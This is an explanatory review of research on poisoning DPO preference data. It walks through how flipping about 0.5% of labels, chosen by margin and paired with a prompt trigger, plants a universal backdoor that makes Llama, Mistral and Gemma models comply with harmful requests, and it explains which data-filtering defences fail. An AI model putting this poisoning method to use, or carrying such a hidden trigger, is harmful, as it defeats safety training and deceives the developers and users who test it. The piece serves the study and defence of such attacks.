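# Poisoning preference data to subvert DPO alignment (Pathmanathan et al. 2024)

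## How models learn from preference pairs, and how the labels can be corrupted

Developers teach language models to be helpful and harmless by training them on pairs of responses, marked to show which one people preferred. In preference poisoning, an attacker alters some of those marks so that the trained model misbehaves. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied how much data an attacker has to alter when the developer uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly. They found that altering 0.5% of the data can be enough to plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, compared with at least 4% for methods built on the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

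The authors, all at the University of Maryland, posted the paper as a preprint in June 2024 and presented it under the same title at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference. The AAAI conference published it in April 2025 as *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* The new title is more accurate because nearly all of the experiments concern DPO.

### Preference pairs and PPO-based RLHF

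A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The pairs in the Maryland experiments come from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected them. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Harmlessness training therefore treats the response they didn't pick as the chosen one. The core dataset has about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

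People disagree and make mistakes, so a training method needs some account of how a judgment relates to the quality of the responses. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
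                    = σ(r(A) − r(B)),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

PPO-based reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on example conversations, which becomes the reference model. In the first stage, they train a separate reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In the second stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty, scaled by a setting called β, grows as the language model strays from the reference model.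 Without this penalty, the language model could drift to odd text that the reward model scores unreliably, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

The labels therefore affect the language model only through the reward model. An attacker who corrupts them has to damage the reward model first, and that damage then has to persist through a second round of training on text the attacker never labelled.

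### How DPO does without the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al. 2023) uses algebra to avoid training a separate reward model. For any reward function r, the second-stage problem of maximizing reward minus the penalty for straying from the reference model has an exact solution. The best model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the best model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels.

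What remains is a loss that involves no separate reward model. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model:

```
implicit reward(y) = β × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )
margin             = implicit reward(chosen) − implicit reward(rejected)
DPO loss           = −log σ(margin)
```

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. DPO averages it over all the pairs and minimizes it like any supervised-learning loss.

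β controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference model, and some numbers make that concrete. Pathmanathan and colleagues used β = 0.1 in most of their experiments. At that setting a margin of 3 requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 30. At β = 1 a difference of 3 would do. With a small β, then, the model has to travel much further from its starting point before the loss on a pair becomes small.

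Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step scales with β and with a gradient weight, σ(−margin), which is the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues found that, in practice, the model could degenerate without this weight.

### One pair, before and after a flip

A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected labels of a pair and leaves the text unchanged. Suppose a model trained on clean data has reached a margin of 3 on a pair. Since σ(3) is about 0.95, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, and the gradient weight is 1 − 0.95, also about 0.05, so further training on this pair barely changes the model. Flipping the label changes the margin to −3, which raises the loss to about 3.05 and the weight to about 0.95. If the margin is 0, a flip reverses the gradient but leaves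 the loss at about 0.69 and the weight at 0.5.

| Pair | Label | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well learned | Correct | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Well learned | Flipped | −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Undecided | Correct | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Undecided | Flipped | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Flipping the label on the undecided pair changes neither its loss nor its weight. It still does damage, because training now raises the probability of the response it would have lowered.

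These weights are for a model that has already learned from clean data. Poisoned training starts from the reference model, where every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. A flipped pair reaches a weight of 0.95 only if the model still learns the correct order from the clean pairs.

Flipping the label changes the push by a total of 1 for both pairs. For the well-learned pair, a push of 0.05 in the right direction becomes a push of 0.95 in the wrong one. For the undecided pair, a push of 0.5 becomes a push of 0.5 the other way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a version of this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* for log-linear policies, which are simplified models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, up to normalization. In such a model, a flip shifts the pair's gradient by the same vector at every point in training.

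An attacker's choice of which pairs to flip may matter, because the pairs' vectors differ in length and direction. In a log-linear policy, a pair's margin measures how far its vector extends in the direction training has moved the parameters from the reference model. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins under a clean model therefore pushes most directly against what clean training taught. This is a reason to expect such flips to do more harm than random ones, though a network with seven billion parameters may not behave like a log-linear policy.

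Pathmanathan and colleagues propose selecting the pairs with the largest margins. They call the ranking quantity the "DPO score", which can be confusing because the term refers to the gradient weight in their formula and to the margin in their description of the method. These give opposite rankings, since a large margin means a small weight. The method ranks by margin, so it picks the pairs that contribute least to training under their correct labels and would produce the largest loss if the labels were flipped.

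### Backdoor and non-backdoor attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting new samples or modifying existing ones. Label flips are the most restricted kind of modification. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai 2026) formally defines an attacker who picks at most K of N pairs, swaps the two responses in each, and changes nothing else. The 0.5% claim refers to the poisoning rate, which is K/N when the attacker flips all K pairs. Attackers who write new pairs or edit the text of a response have more freedom, but they also leave more for someone to notice.

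In a non-backdoor attack, the poisoner only flips labels, aiming to make the model behave worse on ordinary prompts. Clean pairs with similar prompts train the model toward the opposite behavior, so the attacker would probably need to flip many pairs.

In a backdoor attack, the poisoner also adds a trigger, a fixed word or phrase, to the end of each poisoned prompt. This removes most of the conflict between poisoned and clean pairs, because the model can learn to prefer the harmless response in general and the harmful one when the trigger is present. It then passes ordinary safety tests because the testers don't know the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues study universal backdoors, in which the trigger should bring out harmful answers on any topic.

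A backdoor attacker must control the prompt as well as the label during training, and someone must later be able to put the trigger into a prompt to the finished model. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Pathmanathan and colleagues call earlier universal backdoors "less practical" because the annotator has to add triggers to prompts, but their headline figure of 0.5% is for a backdoor with the same requirement.

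### Who could do this

How serious the requirement is depends on who writes the prompts. In Anthropic's setup, the same crowdworker wrote the message and judged the responses. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, the source of the PPO comparison, assume the attacker is such a worker, who submits harmful prompts containing the trigger, receives two responses from the model, and marks the worse one as better. The attacker cannot choose the text of the responses. They note that a developer could make the pipeline more robust by having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses.

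A single worker can produce a large share of the data. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of theirs at one stage, an average of about 4% each. A dishonest worker with that share could poison 0.5% of the data by corrupting one label in eight. Anthropic's few checks would probably have missed this, since it spot-checked how well workers wrote and did not filter them by label quality. When its researchers later compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, and a few hundred flipped labels are hard to notice among that much honest disagreement. Harmful prompts would not expose the attacker either, since workers on the harmlessness task are supposed to write them.

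Contributors to public datasets could also poison preference data. Collecting preferences is expensive, so developers often reuse published ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider an outsider who adds new pairs to such a dataset but cannot control how anyone trains on it. One of the two datasets they poison takes its labels from Reddit users' votes, so in principle anyone with an account can influence it. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) add that model owners usually cannot trace how their preference data was produced, whether by human annotators or by another company's model.

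Ordinary chatbot users have the least control, but there are many of them, and some providers train on their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only send prompts and vote responses up or down. The model writes every response, so the attacker has to get it to produce the unwanted text before rewarding it. This was enough to plant false facts and insecure coding habits. Most of the experiments used a training method for single up-or-down votes, but the attack also worked with DPO.

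Score-selected poisoning, the method behind the 0.5% figure, requires much more than this. The attacker trains a DPO model on the clean dataset, computes the margin of every pair, ranks the pairs by margin, and alters those at the top. This requires the complete dataset, enough computing power for a training run, and a model similar enough to the victim's for the ranking to still apply. A crowdworker sees only their own pairs and could at best flip the most promising of those. Someone who can only add pairs to a public dataset cannot flip the ones already there. The method best suits an attacker who can edit the assembled dataset, for instance by republishing an altered copy that developers then download.

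Pathmanathan and colleagues describe their selection methods as white-box, meaning that they assume the attacker knows the system's inner workings. According to NIST, researchers study such attacks mainly to learn how a system performs against a worst-case adversary, so the 0.5% is best read as a worst-case figure. Random poisoning, which alters pairs regardless of their margins, requires no such knowledge and is closer to what a crowdworker could do.

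## The training experiments: which labels were flipped and what the models then did

Pathmanathan and colleagues altered a small share of a preference dataset, trained a model on it with DPO, and measured how harmful its answers became. They repeated this with different models, poisoning rates and rules for choosing which pairs to alter.

### Four ways of choosing pairs

Random poisoning is the baseline. The other three methods first train a model with DPO on the clean dataset, then use it to choose which pairs to alter.

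Score-selected poisoning ranks the pairs by their margin under the clean model and alters those at the top.

Gradient projection selects the preference pairs whose gradients extend furthest in the direction of the average gradient. A pair's gradient determines how training on that pair would change the model's parameters. Gradients for a model with seven billion parameters are unwieldy, so Pathmanathan and colleagues used only those for the small set of parameters they were training, and compressed them with random projections that roughly preserve inner products. Skipping the compression gave about the same results.

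The fourth method adds topic clustering to the margin ranking. For example, if the largest margins all came from prompts about violent crime, the backdoor might not work on prompts about privacy. The attacker therefore takes a larger set of high-margin pairs, groups the prompts by topic using embeddings from BERT (a language model that turns text into vectors), and selects pairs evenly from the groups.

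"DPO score" can mean either the margin or the gradient weight, which rank the original pairs in opposite orders. Flipping a label swaps the two responses and reverses the sign of the margin, so the gradient weight on the flipped pair is σ(margin). Ranking the original pairs by margin therefore gives the same order as ranking the flipped pairs by gradient weight, as long as the clean model computes both scores.

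Pathmanathan and colleagues give a similar explanation for why margin selection works. They suspect it amounts to "error maximization" on the clean learning process, meaning that the attacker picks the flips on which a cleanly trained model would have the largest error. They cite earlier attacks on support vector machines, a much older kind of classifier, that chose label flips on the same principle. None of their experiments isolates this cause, and mathematical analyses, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, came later.

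Choosing pairs with large margins may also work better than flipping at random for a simpler reason, which is that it avoids pairs where neither response is clearly worse. *Less is More* (2025), a study of how to select preference data for DPO, found that margins cluster around zero on several datasets, including Anthropic's, and took this as a sign of ambiguous labels. A random flip will therefore often swap two similar responses, which teaches the model little about being harmful.

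### Models, data and scoring

The training data was the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, which has 42,537 pairs. A poisoning rate of 0.5% is about 212 pairs, and 5% is about 2,127.

Pathmanathan et al. attacked three open models of about seven billion parameters each: Meta's Llama 2 7B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Google's Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. DPO's β parameter was 0.1 except in the runs that varied it. The batch size was 16, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5% a poisoned pair appeared about once every 12 or 13 training steps.

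To measure harm, the authors used 200 prompts from the test set and scored the answers in two ways:

- A clean reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, rated each model's answers with and without the trigger. The score is the gap between the two ratings, so zero means the trigger did nothing. If the reward model's scale follows Bradley-Terry, a gap of 2.5 means that a person would prefer the answer without the trigger about 92% of the time.
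- GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A 1 is a refusal or a redirection, a 3 engages with the request without precautions but isn't glaringly inappropriate, and a 5 carries it out completely.

GPT-4 scores the triggered answer by itself, without subtracting a baseline. Models trained with hardly any poisoned data still scored about 2, so 2 is the level to compare against. An average of 3.4 could come from middling answers throughout or from a mix of refusals and full compliance.

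### What the backdoors did

The table gives the results after five epochs, an epoch being one full pass through the training data. Higher numbers mean more harm.

| Model and measure | Pairs chosen | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 | Random | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| | By margin | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.32 |
| Llama 2 7B, clean reward | Random | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
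| | By margin | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B, clean reward | Random | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| | By margin | 1.62 | 4.57 | 6.22 | 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B, clean reward | Random | −0.12 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 6.27 |
| | By margin | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 7.23 |

The paper's most solid result is that poisoning pairs chosen by margin is more effective than poisoning random pairs in every column. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs clearly affects all three models when the pairs are chosen by margin, but has almost no effect on any of them when the pairs are chosen at random.

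The stronger claim, that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs chosen by margin does about as much as poisoning 4–5% at random, is supported mostly by the GPT-4 scores for Llama, which are almost identical at 3.42 for the selected pairs and 3.43 for 4% random poisoning. The claim fails on the clean reward for all three models after five epochs. Llama reaches 2.46 with the selected pairs against 3.02 with 4% random poisoning, Mistral 1.62 against 3.01, and Gemma 2.49 against 5.25, so the selected pairs achieve only about half the effect on Mistral and Gemma. They fall even further short of 5% random poisoning.

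After three epochs of training Llama, poisoning the 0.5% of pairs chosen by margin has more effect on the clean reward than poisoning 4% at random, with scores of 2.09 and 1.67. Random poisoning catches up over the next two epochs. On the GPT-4 score, the order at three epochs is reversed, with 2.61 for the selected pairs and 3.18 for the random ones. Whether 0.5% is enough to match 4% therefore depends on the model, the measure and the length of training.

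The evidence for selection is much stronger at a poisoning rate of 1%. Selected pairs at that rate score 2.95 on Llama, against 3.02 for random poisoning at 4%, and 5.00 on Gemma, against 5.25. On Mistral they score 4.57, well above random poisoning at either 4% or 5%. Margin selection therefore seems to cut the number of pairs the attacker must poison by a factor of about four, fairly consistently. The factor of eight or ten in the headline claim is at the favourable end of the results. Even with selection, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs (about 43) had little effect on Llama and Mistral, the only models with reported results at that rate.

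The random baseline is unsteady. By GPT-4's ratings, Llama is less harmful at 5% random poisoning than at 4%, but by the clean reward it is more harmful. With 200 prompts on a five-point scale, the standard error from the choice of prompts can't exceed about 0.14, so the half-point drop in GPT-4's rating probably comes more from which pairs were randomly chosen, or from chance in training. The tables give averages without error ranges, so a gap as small as 3.42 against 3.43 is little evidence of a real difference.

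Random poisoning can also work at lower rates on other models. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, followed the same flipping set-up on the same harmlessness data with newer models. On Alibaba's small Qwen3 1.7B model, random poisoning at 2% produced harmful compliance on every triggered test prompt. When the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples in the earlier fine-tuning stage, poisoning 1% of the preference pairs produced nearly the same result. Sanderson and colleagues judged success by reading the answers, so their percentages can't be converted into GPT-4 or reward scores, but they suggest that 4–5% is not a fixed threshold for random poisoning of DPO.

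### Longer training and a looser leash

On Llama's GPT-4 score, the results most favourable to the 0.5% claim come from training for five epochs. After two epochs, poisoning 0.5% of the data, chosen by margin, gives Llama a GPT-4 score of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random poisoning. On the clean reward, Llama shows a modest effect of 0.78, while Mistral shows none, with 0.29 for selected pairs and 0.35 for random ones. Only Gemma has a substantial backdoor by then, at 2.65.

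Doubling the poisoning rate to 1% removes most of this dependence on long training for Mistral and Gemma. After two epochs they score 3.59 and 5.33, while Llama is still at 1.32. Training briefly gives a developer some protection against the smallest attacks, but much less against slightly larger ones.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the effect of poisoning grows with the number of epochs, most clearly when the poison is weak. With 4% random poisoning, Llama's score on the clean reward rises from 0.41 after two epochs to 3.02 after five. When the same amount is chosen by margin, the score rises only from 5.42 to 5.55, because the poison has nearly its full effect from the start. But with a 0.5% backdoor, Gemma's score peaks at 3.17 after three epochs and then falls to 2.49.

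In tests at 4% and 5% poisoning, lowering β made Llama more vulnerable. This is to be expected, since a lower β lets all the training pairs, including the poisoned ones, pull the model further from the reference model. A developer could raise β as a precaution, but that would also limit what the model learns from the clean pairs. Very low values cause problems even without an attack. *Less is More* shows Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models giving abnormal responses after DPO training with β at 0.01.

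### Why the more elaborate selection methods did worse

Gradient projection over the whole dataset beat random poisoning but was less effective than margin selection. Pathmanathan et al. also used projection as a second filter, choosing a smaller set from the 5% of pairs with the largest margins, and compared this with selecting by margin alone. On Mistral after five epochs, the extra step lowered the clean reward score from 1.62 to 0.55 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and from 4.57 to 2.82 at 1%. It made no difference at 4%, which is unsurprising because both methods then select four-fifths of the same pool.

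A likely reason is that the two criteria conflict. A pair's DPO gradient is scaled by a weight that, under the correct label, is close to zero when the margin is large. If the projections used the full gradient, as the description suggests, the pairs that the clean model had learned best would have very small projections, and the filter would favour pairs with smaller margins.

Topic clustering made almost no difference. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Mistral scored 1.62 with plain margin selection, 1.87 with three clusters and 1.73 with ten. At 1%, the clustered versions scored slightly lower, at 4.32 and 4.35 against 4.57. Gaps this small could easily be noise. Either the largest margins already cover a reasonable spread of topics, or a backdoor learned on some kinds of harm carries over to others. The attacker gets the best results from the informed method that takes the least compute of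 the three, since it needs only the probabilities of the responses and no gradients.

### Flipping labels without a trigger

Non-backdoor attacks needed far more poisoned data than backdoor attacks. On Mistral, flipping the 25% of pairs with the largest margins did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random. Even backdoor attacks using random pairs worked significantly better than non-backdoor attacks using selected pairs. The paper describes poisoning 25% of the data as impractical, which seems right, since it means changing more than 10,000 labels.

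When half the pairs are flipped at random, each label is equally likely to favour the better or the worse response, so on average the model learns nothing about which to prefer. Flipping a well-chosen quarter of the pairs did about as much damage. The large-margin pairs apparently account for a big share of what the model learns from harmlessness training.

These results are fairly reassuring for defenders when prompts are ordinary, but worrying when prompts contain triggers. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking prompts for adversarial changes when collecting preferences, because an attacker who can alter only the labels has a much harder job.

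### Do the same pairs work on every model?

An attacker without access to the victim's model could rank the pairs with an open model and hope that the victim's model would rank them similarly. Pathmanathan et al. measured the overlap in selected pairs between their three models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 pairs, while two random sets of that size would share about one. Llama had almost no overlap with either.

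This test measures only how much the pairs selected using different models overlap. Pathmanathan and colleagues leave to future work the attack that would show whether pairs selected using one model can poison another. That attack could succeed even if the overlap is low, because two models could rank different pairs at the top while both sets work reasonably well on either model.

*Less is More* also gives some reason to expect more transfer than these figures suggest, because it found that margins computed by different models were highly correlated across its datasets. Two highly correlated rankings of 42,537 pairs can still share few of their top 212, so a 22% overlap isn't surprising. The near-total mismatch with Llama is harder to reconcile with a high correlation, and may come from something particular to that model or its training.

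### Three ways to filter out the poison

The AAAI version of the paper also tests three defences, all of which search the training data for suspicious pairs so that the developer can delete them. The ideas come largely from work on image classifiers. The tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, ten times the rate in the paper's headline claim.

Spectral signatures is a method for detecting poisoned examples from a network's last-layer embeddings, the vectors it computes just before its output. In image classifiers, poisoned examples tend to separate from clean ones along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, so deleting the most extreme examples removes most of the poisoned ones. The language models' embeddings showed no such separation, even with a backdoor that worked well.

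Gradient clustering relies on the observation that the gradients of effective poisons separate from those of other data early in training. The developer clusters the gradients and drops the data in the sparse clusters. Pathmanathan et al. tried this on Llama with five and ten clusters, after two, three and four epochs. The poison was spread through the large clusters along with the clean data. Some clusters consisted mostly of poisoned pairs, but they contained one to five pairs each, so deleting them would have changed very little.

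The last filter removes pairs according to their loss. The usual method deletes those with the highest loss, because a mislabelled pair should be hard to learn. On Mistral, deleting the top 10% left most of the poisoned pairs in the data, whether the attacker had chosen them at random, by margin or by gradient projection. Deleting the 10% with the *lowest* loss worked far better against margin selection, removing about 60% of the poisoned pairs.

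It makes sense that the poisoned pairs have low loss in a backdoor attack. The filter measures loss under a model that has already trained on the poisoned data, and the trigger lets that model learn the flipped preferences without giving up the normal ones. Pairs with clearly different responses are easy to learn in either order. This complicates the paper's explanation of why margin selection works, because the chosen flips would be the worst errors for a clean model, but a poisoned model fits most of them unusually well.

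Even if a filter catches 60% of the 2,127 poisoned pairs, about 851 remain in a dataset of about 38,283, a poisoning rate of 2.2%. That is more than twice the 1% at which margin selection worked well on Mistral. The remaining poisoned pairs may be less effective than average, because the filter removes the ones the model learned most easily. The authors report how much poison the filters found, but not how a model trained on the remaining data behaves. The filter also removes nearly 3,000 clean pairs.

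If the low-loss filter caught the same share of poisoned pairs in an attack at 0.5%, the remaining poisoning rate would be only 0.2%, possibly too low for a working backdoor. But it might catch a smaller share, because a model trained on so few poisoned pairs learns the backdoor less well, and their loss might not fall low enough for the filter to flag them. The filter also failed to catch poisoned pairs chosen at random or by gradient projection, so a developer would have to know how the attacker chose the pairs before relying on it.

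## Comparing the DPO results with experiments on PPO

The PPO figure in the headline claim comes from Rando and Tramèr, who planted the same kind of backdoor in models trained with PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues copied much of that set-up, including the harmlessness data, the trigger at the end of the prompt and the use of a clean reward model for evaluation. This makes the two studies easier to compare than most, but they differ in ways that affect the result.

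### Where the PPO figure comes from

Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained reward models on preference data in which 0.5% to 10% of the pairs were poisoned, in most cases chosen at random, and then used PPO to train language models against the 7B reward models.

The reward models were easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr measured accuracy as the share of about 2,200 test pairs on which the reward model scored the safer response higher. Without poisoning, the 7B model was 73% accurate, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs cut its accuracy to 42.5% with the trigger, but accuracy without the trigger was 74.5%. At 5% poisoning, accuracy with the trigger was 28%, which is about as low as it can go, since reversing every judgment of the unpoisoned model would give 27%.

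Backdooring the language models took much more poisoning than backdooring the reward models. Rando and Tramèr collected answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and removed the trigger before scoring so that the clean reward model would compare only the answers. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared at 5% poisoning and grew stronger at 10%. At 4%, the reward model's accuracy had already fallen to 30%, but the language model did not yet show the backdoor.

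This threshold depended on the training and the target. At 3% poisoning, one epoch of PPO did not produce a backdoor, but two epochs produced one weaker than at 5%. An attack restricted to prompts about murder also worked at 3%, though it generalized poorly to other topics. The "at least 4%" in the DPO paper's abstract matches neither the standard attack, which needed 5%, nor the easier variants, which worked at 3%. In their introduction, Pathmanathan and colleagues put the figure at 3–4%.

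### Selected pairs for DPO, random pairs for PPO

The 0.5% figure is for pairs chosen by margin, and the 5% figure is for pairs chosen at random. The headline gap therefore reflects both the training method and how the pairs were chosen.

The gap disappears when both attackers choose at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues write that DPO and PPO both failed at around 4% to 5% poisoning, with DPO no more vulnerable than PPO. They also compared the two directly at 10% random poisoning, with β at 0.1 for both. They trained PPO's reward model for one epoch and then ran PPO for one epoch, while DPO got two epochs because it has no separate reward model. The clean reward model gave both methods similar scores. This comparison is limited evidence that the methods are equally vulnerable, because 10% is about twice the rate at which PPO fails, and they could score alike there but still differ at 2%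 or 3%.

Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure for PPO also comes from less training than the 0.5% figure for DPO, one epoch rather than five. A second epoch of PPO was enough to make 3% poisoning work, so five might lower the threshold further, but neither study tested five epochs of PPO.

Neither study defined success in advance. Rando and Tramèr looked at the distribution of reward scores and judged when a backdoor had emerged. Pathmanathan and colleagues averaged a harm score over 200 prompts and compared it with other averages. A DPO backdoor that they count as working with 0.5% of the data poisoned might have failed by Rando and Tramèr's standard, or some of the PPO backdoors that failed at 3% and 4% might have received a modest score on the DPO paper's scale.

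For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning that came before preference training, unlike in the DPO experiments. This probably made PPO look easier to attack, though they say the attack also works without poisoned fine-tuning data.

### Does selection help against PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues respond to the objection that the DPO and PPO attackers were unequal. They write that selecting pairs by reward gap did not make poisoning more efficient in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. If so, choosing pairs at random did not put the PPO attacker at a disadvantage.

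The evidence for this comes from what Rando and Tramèr call an oracle attack, which poisons the pairs whose two responses differ most in reward, as measured by a clean reward model. This is the closest PPO counterpart to ranking pairs by their DPO margin. Most of the results concern only the reward model. The table gives its accuracy with the trigger present, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

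| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% |

On average the two attacks are very close, as Rando and Tramèr say, but selection made the attack about 7 points weaker at 0.5% and about 9 points stronger at 3%, where it did as much damage as 5% random poisoning. With 2,200 test pairs, the sampling error on each figure is only about 1 point. However, the paper gives one number per setting, so chance in training could still explain both gaps. From 4% upward, both sets of results are too close to the floor to show a difference.

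Accuracy is also a coarse measure of how PPO will behave with a reward model, because PPO responds to the size of the reward, while accuracy only records which response scored higher. Rando and Tramèr make a similar point, noting that the reward model's confidence in its wrong answers grows with the poisoning rate. A selected attack might raise that confidence without changing accuracy much.

Rando and Tramèr report only one oracle run on the language model itself, at a 3% poisoning rate. They report that the murder-only attack succeeded at that rate, but they don't claim success for the oracle attack. It isn't clear exactly what they tested, because they define the oracle attack without a topic limit but describe the run in their discussion as poisoning the most harmful conversations about murder. Even if the oracle attack clearly failed at 3%, selecting the most harmful examples could still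 lower the poisoning rate needed for success from 5% to 4%.

The benefit of choosing which pairs to poison can persist through both stages of PPO-based RLHF, as an earlier experiment with a different goal shows. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in another public dataset to make a LLaMA 7B model write longer answers. Their method favours flips that reward much longer responses, and it skips pairs with a large reward gap to avoid damaging safety training. After PPO, the poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when they flipped suitable pairs at random. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86 with selection and to 74 without. The comparison with the DPO results is imperfect, because length is probably easier for a reward model to learn than harmfulness, and skipping pairs with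 large gaps is close to the opposite of margin selection.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) later used the same selection method on DPO in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, which allows a rough comparison. They also poisoned 5% of the data, and trained Llama 2 7B for three epochs. On a version of the dataset that Wang and colleagues had used, answers became 29% longer on average, compared with 36% when calculated from the PPO averages above. The two studies used different generations of Llama, different amounts of data and slightly different ways of averaging, so it means little that the PPO figure is higher. But the results give no sign that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO when both attackers select their pairs. On Anthropic's data, the DPO attack more than doubled the length of answers, so the choice of dataset may matter most.

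No study up to late 2026 appears to have tested DPO and PPO under matched conditions against an attacker who tries to induce harmful behaviour by poisoning selected preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues trained models with both methods, but randomly chose which pairs to poison for DPO. A theoretical comparison, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), covers attackers who add pairs and leaves label flips to future work.

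### Could the second stage protect PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage structure makes it robust to efficient attacks. Rando and Tramèr's results partly fit this. With 4% of the data poisoned, the reward model reversed nearly all the judgments it could, but the language model was still not corrupted.

Their account of the PPO stage also suggests why the choice of which pairs to poison might matter less in PPO. They assume that developers reuse the same prompts for PPO, so more poisoning both makes the reward model more confident and puts the trigger in more of the PPO prompts. Choosing better pairs can help only with the reward model. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, one PPO prompt in 200 contains the trigger, however well the attacker chose the pairs. The language model must also produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it, whereas DPO supplies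 one directly as the chosen response. If this is right, developers could make the attack even harder by using new prompts for PPO.

However, DPO models can also learn to prefer the attacker's responses without reliably producing them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained a Pythia model and a Qwen model for one epoch of DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs. After training, the models preferred the attacker's response on about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%. But on new prompts, the Pythia model produced the attacker's intended behaviour only 30% of the time, and the Qwen model 7%. One explanation the paper offers is that DPO trains a model to rank one response above the other, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred response likely.

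A reward model's accuracy is a poor comparison for a DPO model's answers. Randomly poisoning 0.5% of the pairs pushes a reward model below chance on triggered prompts but has almost no effect on what a DPO model writes. If PPO's second stage, reinforcement learning against the reward model, were its main protection, PPO should also resist random poisoning better than DPO, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found the two about equal. Their explanation could still be right, but only for attacks that select which pairs to poison. Testing this would take PPO runs with 1% or 2% of the pairs poisoned, chosen selectively in some runs and randomly in others, with enough repeats to tell a real difference from chance.

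Pathmanathan and colleagues also attribute DPO's weakness to the fact that it is a form of supervised learning. Rando and Tramèr's results don't fit this explanation well. When they trained models on poisoned data using only supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor did not carry over to unseen prompts, even at 5% and 10% poisoning, and they credited PPO with making it universal. DPO backdoors do work on unseen prompts, so in this respect DPO behaves more like PPO than like supervised fine-tuning.

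### What later DPO experiments add

Fu and colleagues ran no PPO experiments for their benchmark, PoisonBench, but they used DPO to train 22 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with three models in the 2024 paper. They tested two kinds of backdoor. In one, they rewrote 3% of the chosen responses to mention a brand, a politician or a political topic. In the other, they flipped 5% of the labels in a second dataset to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. They prioritized flipping pairs of similar overall quality, because those flips are harder to notice, so this doesn't test margin selection.

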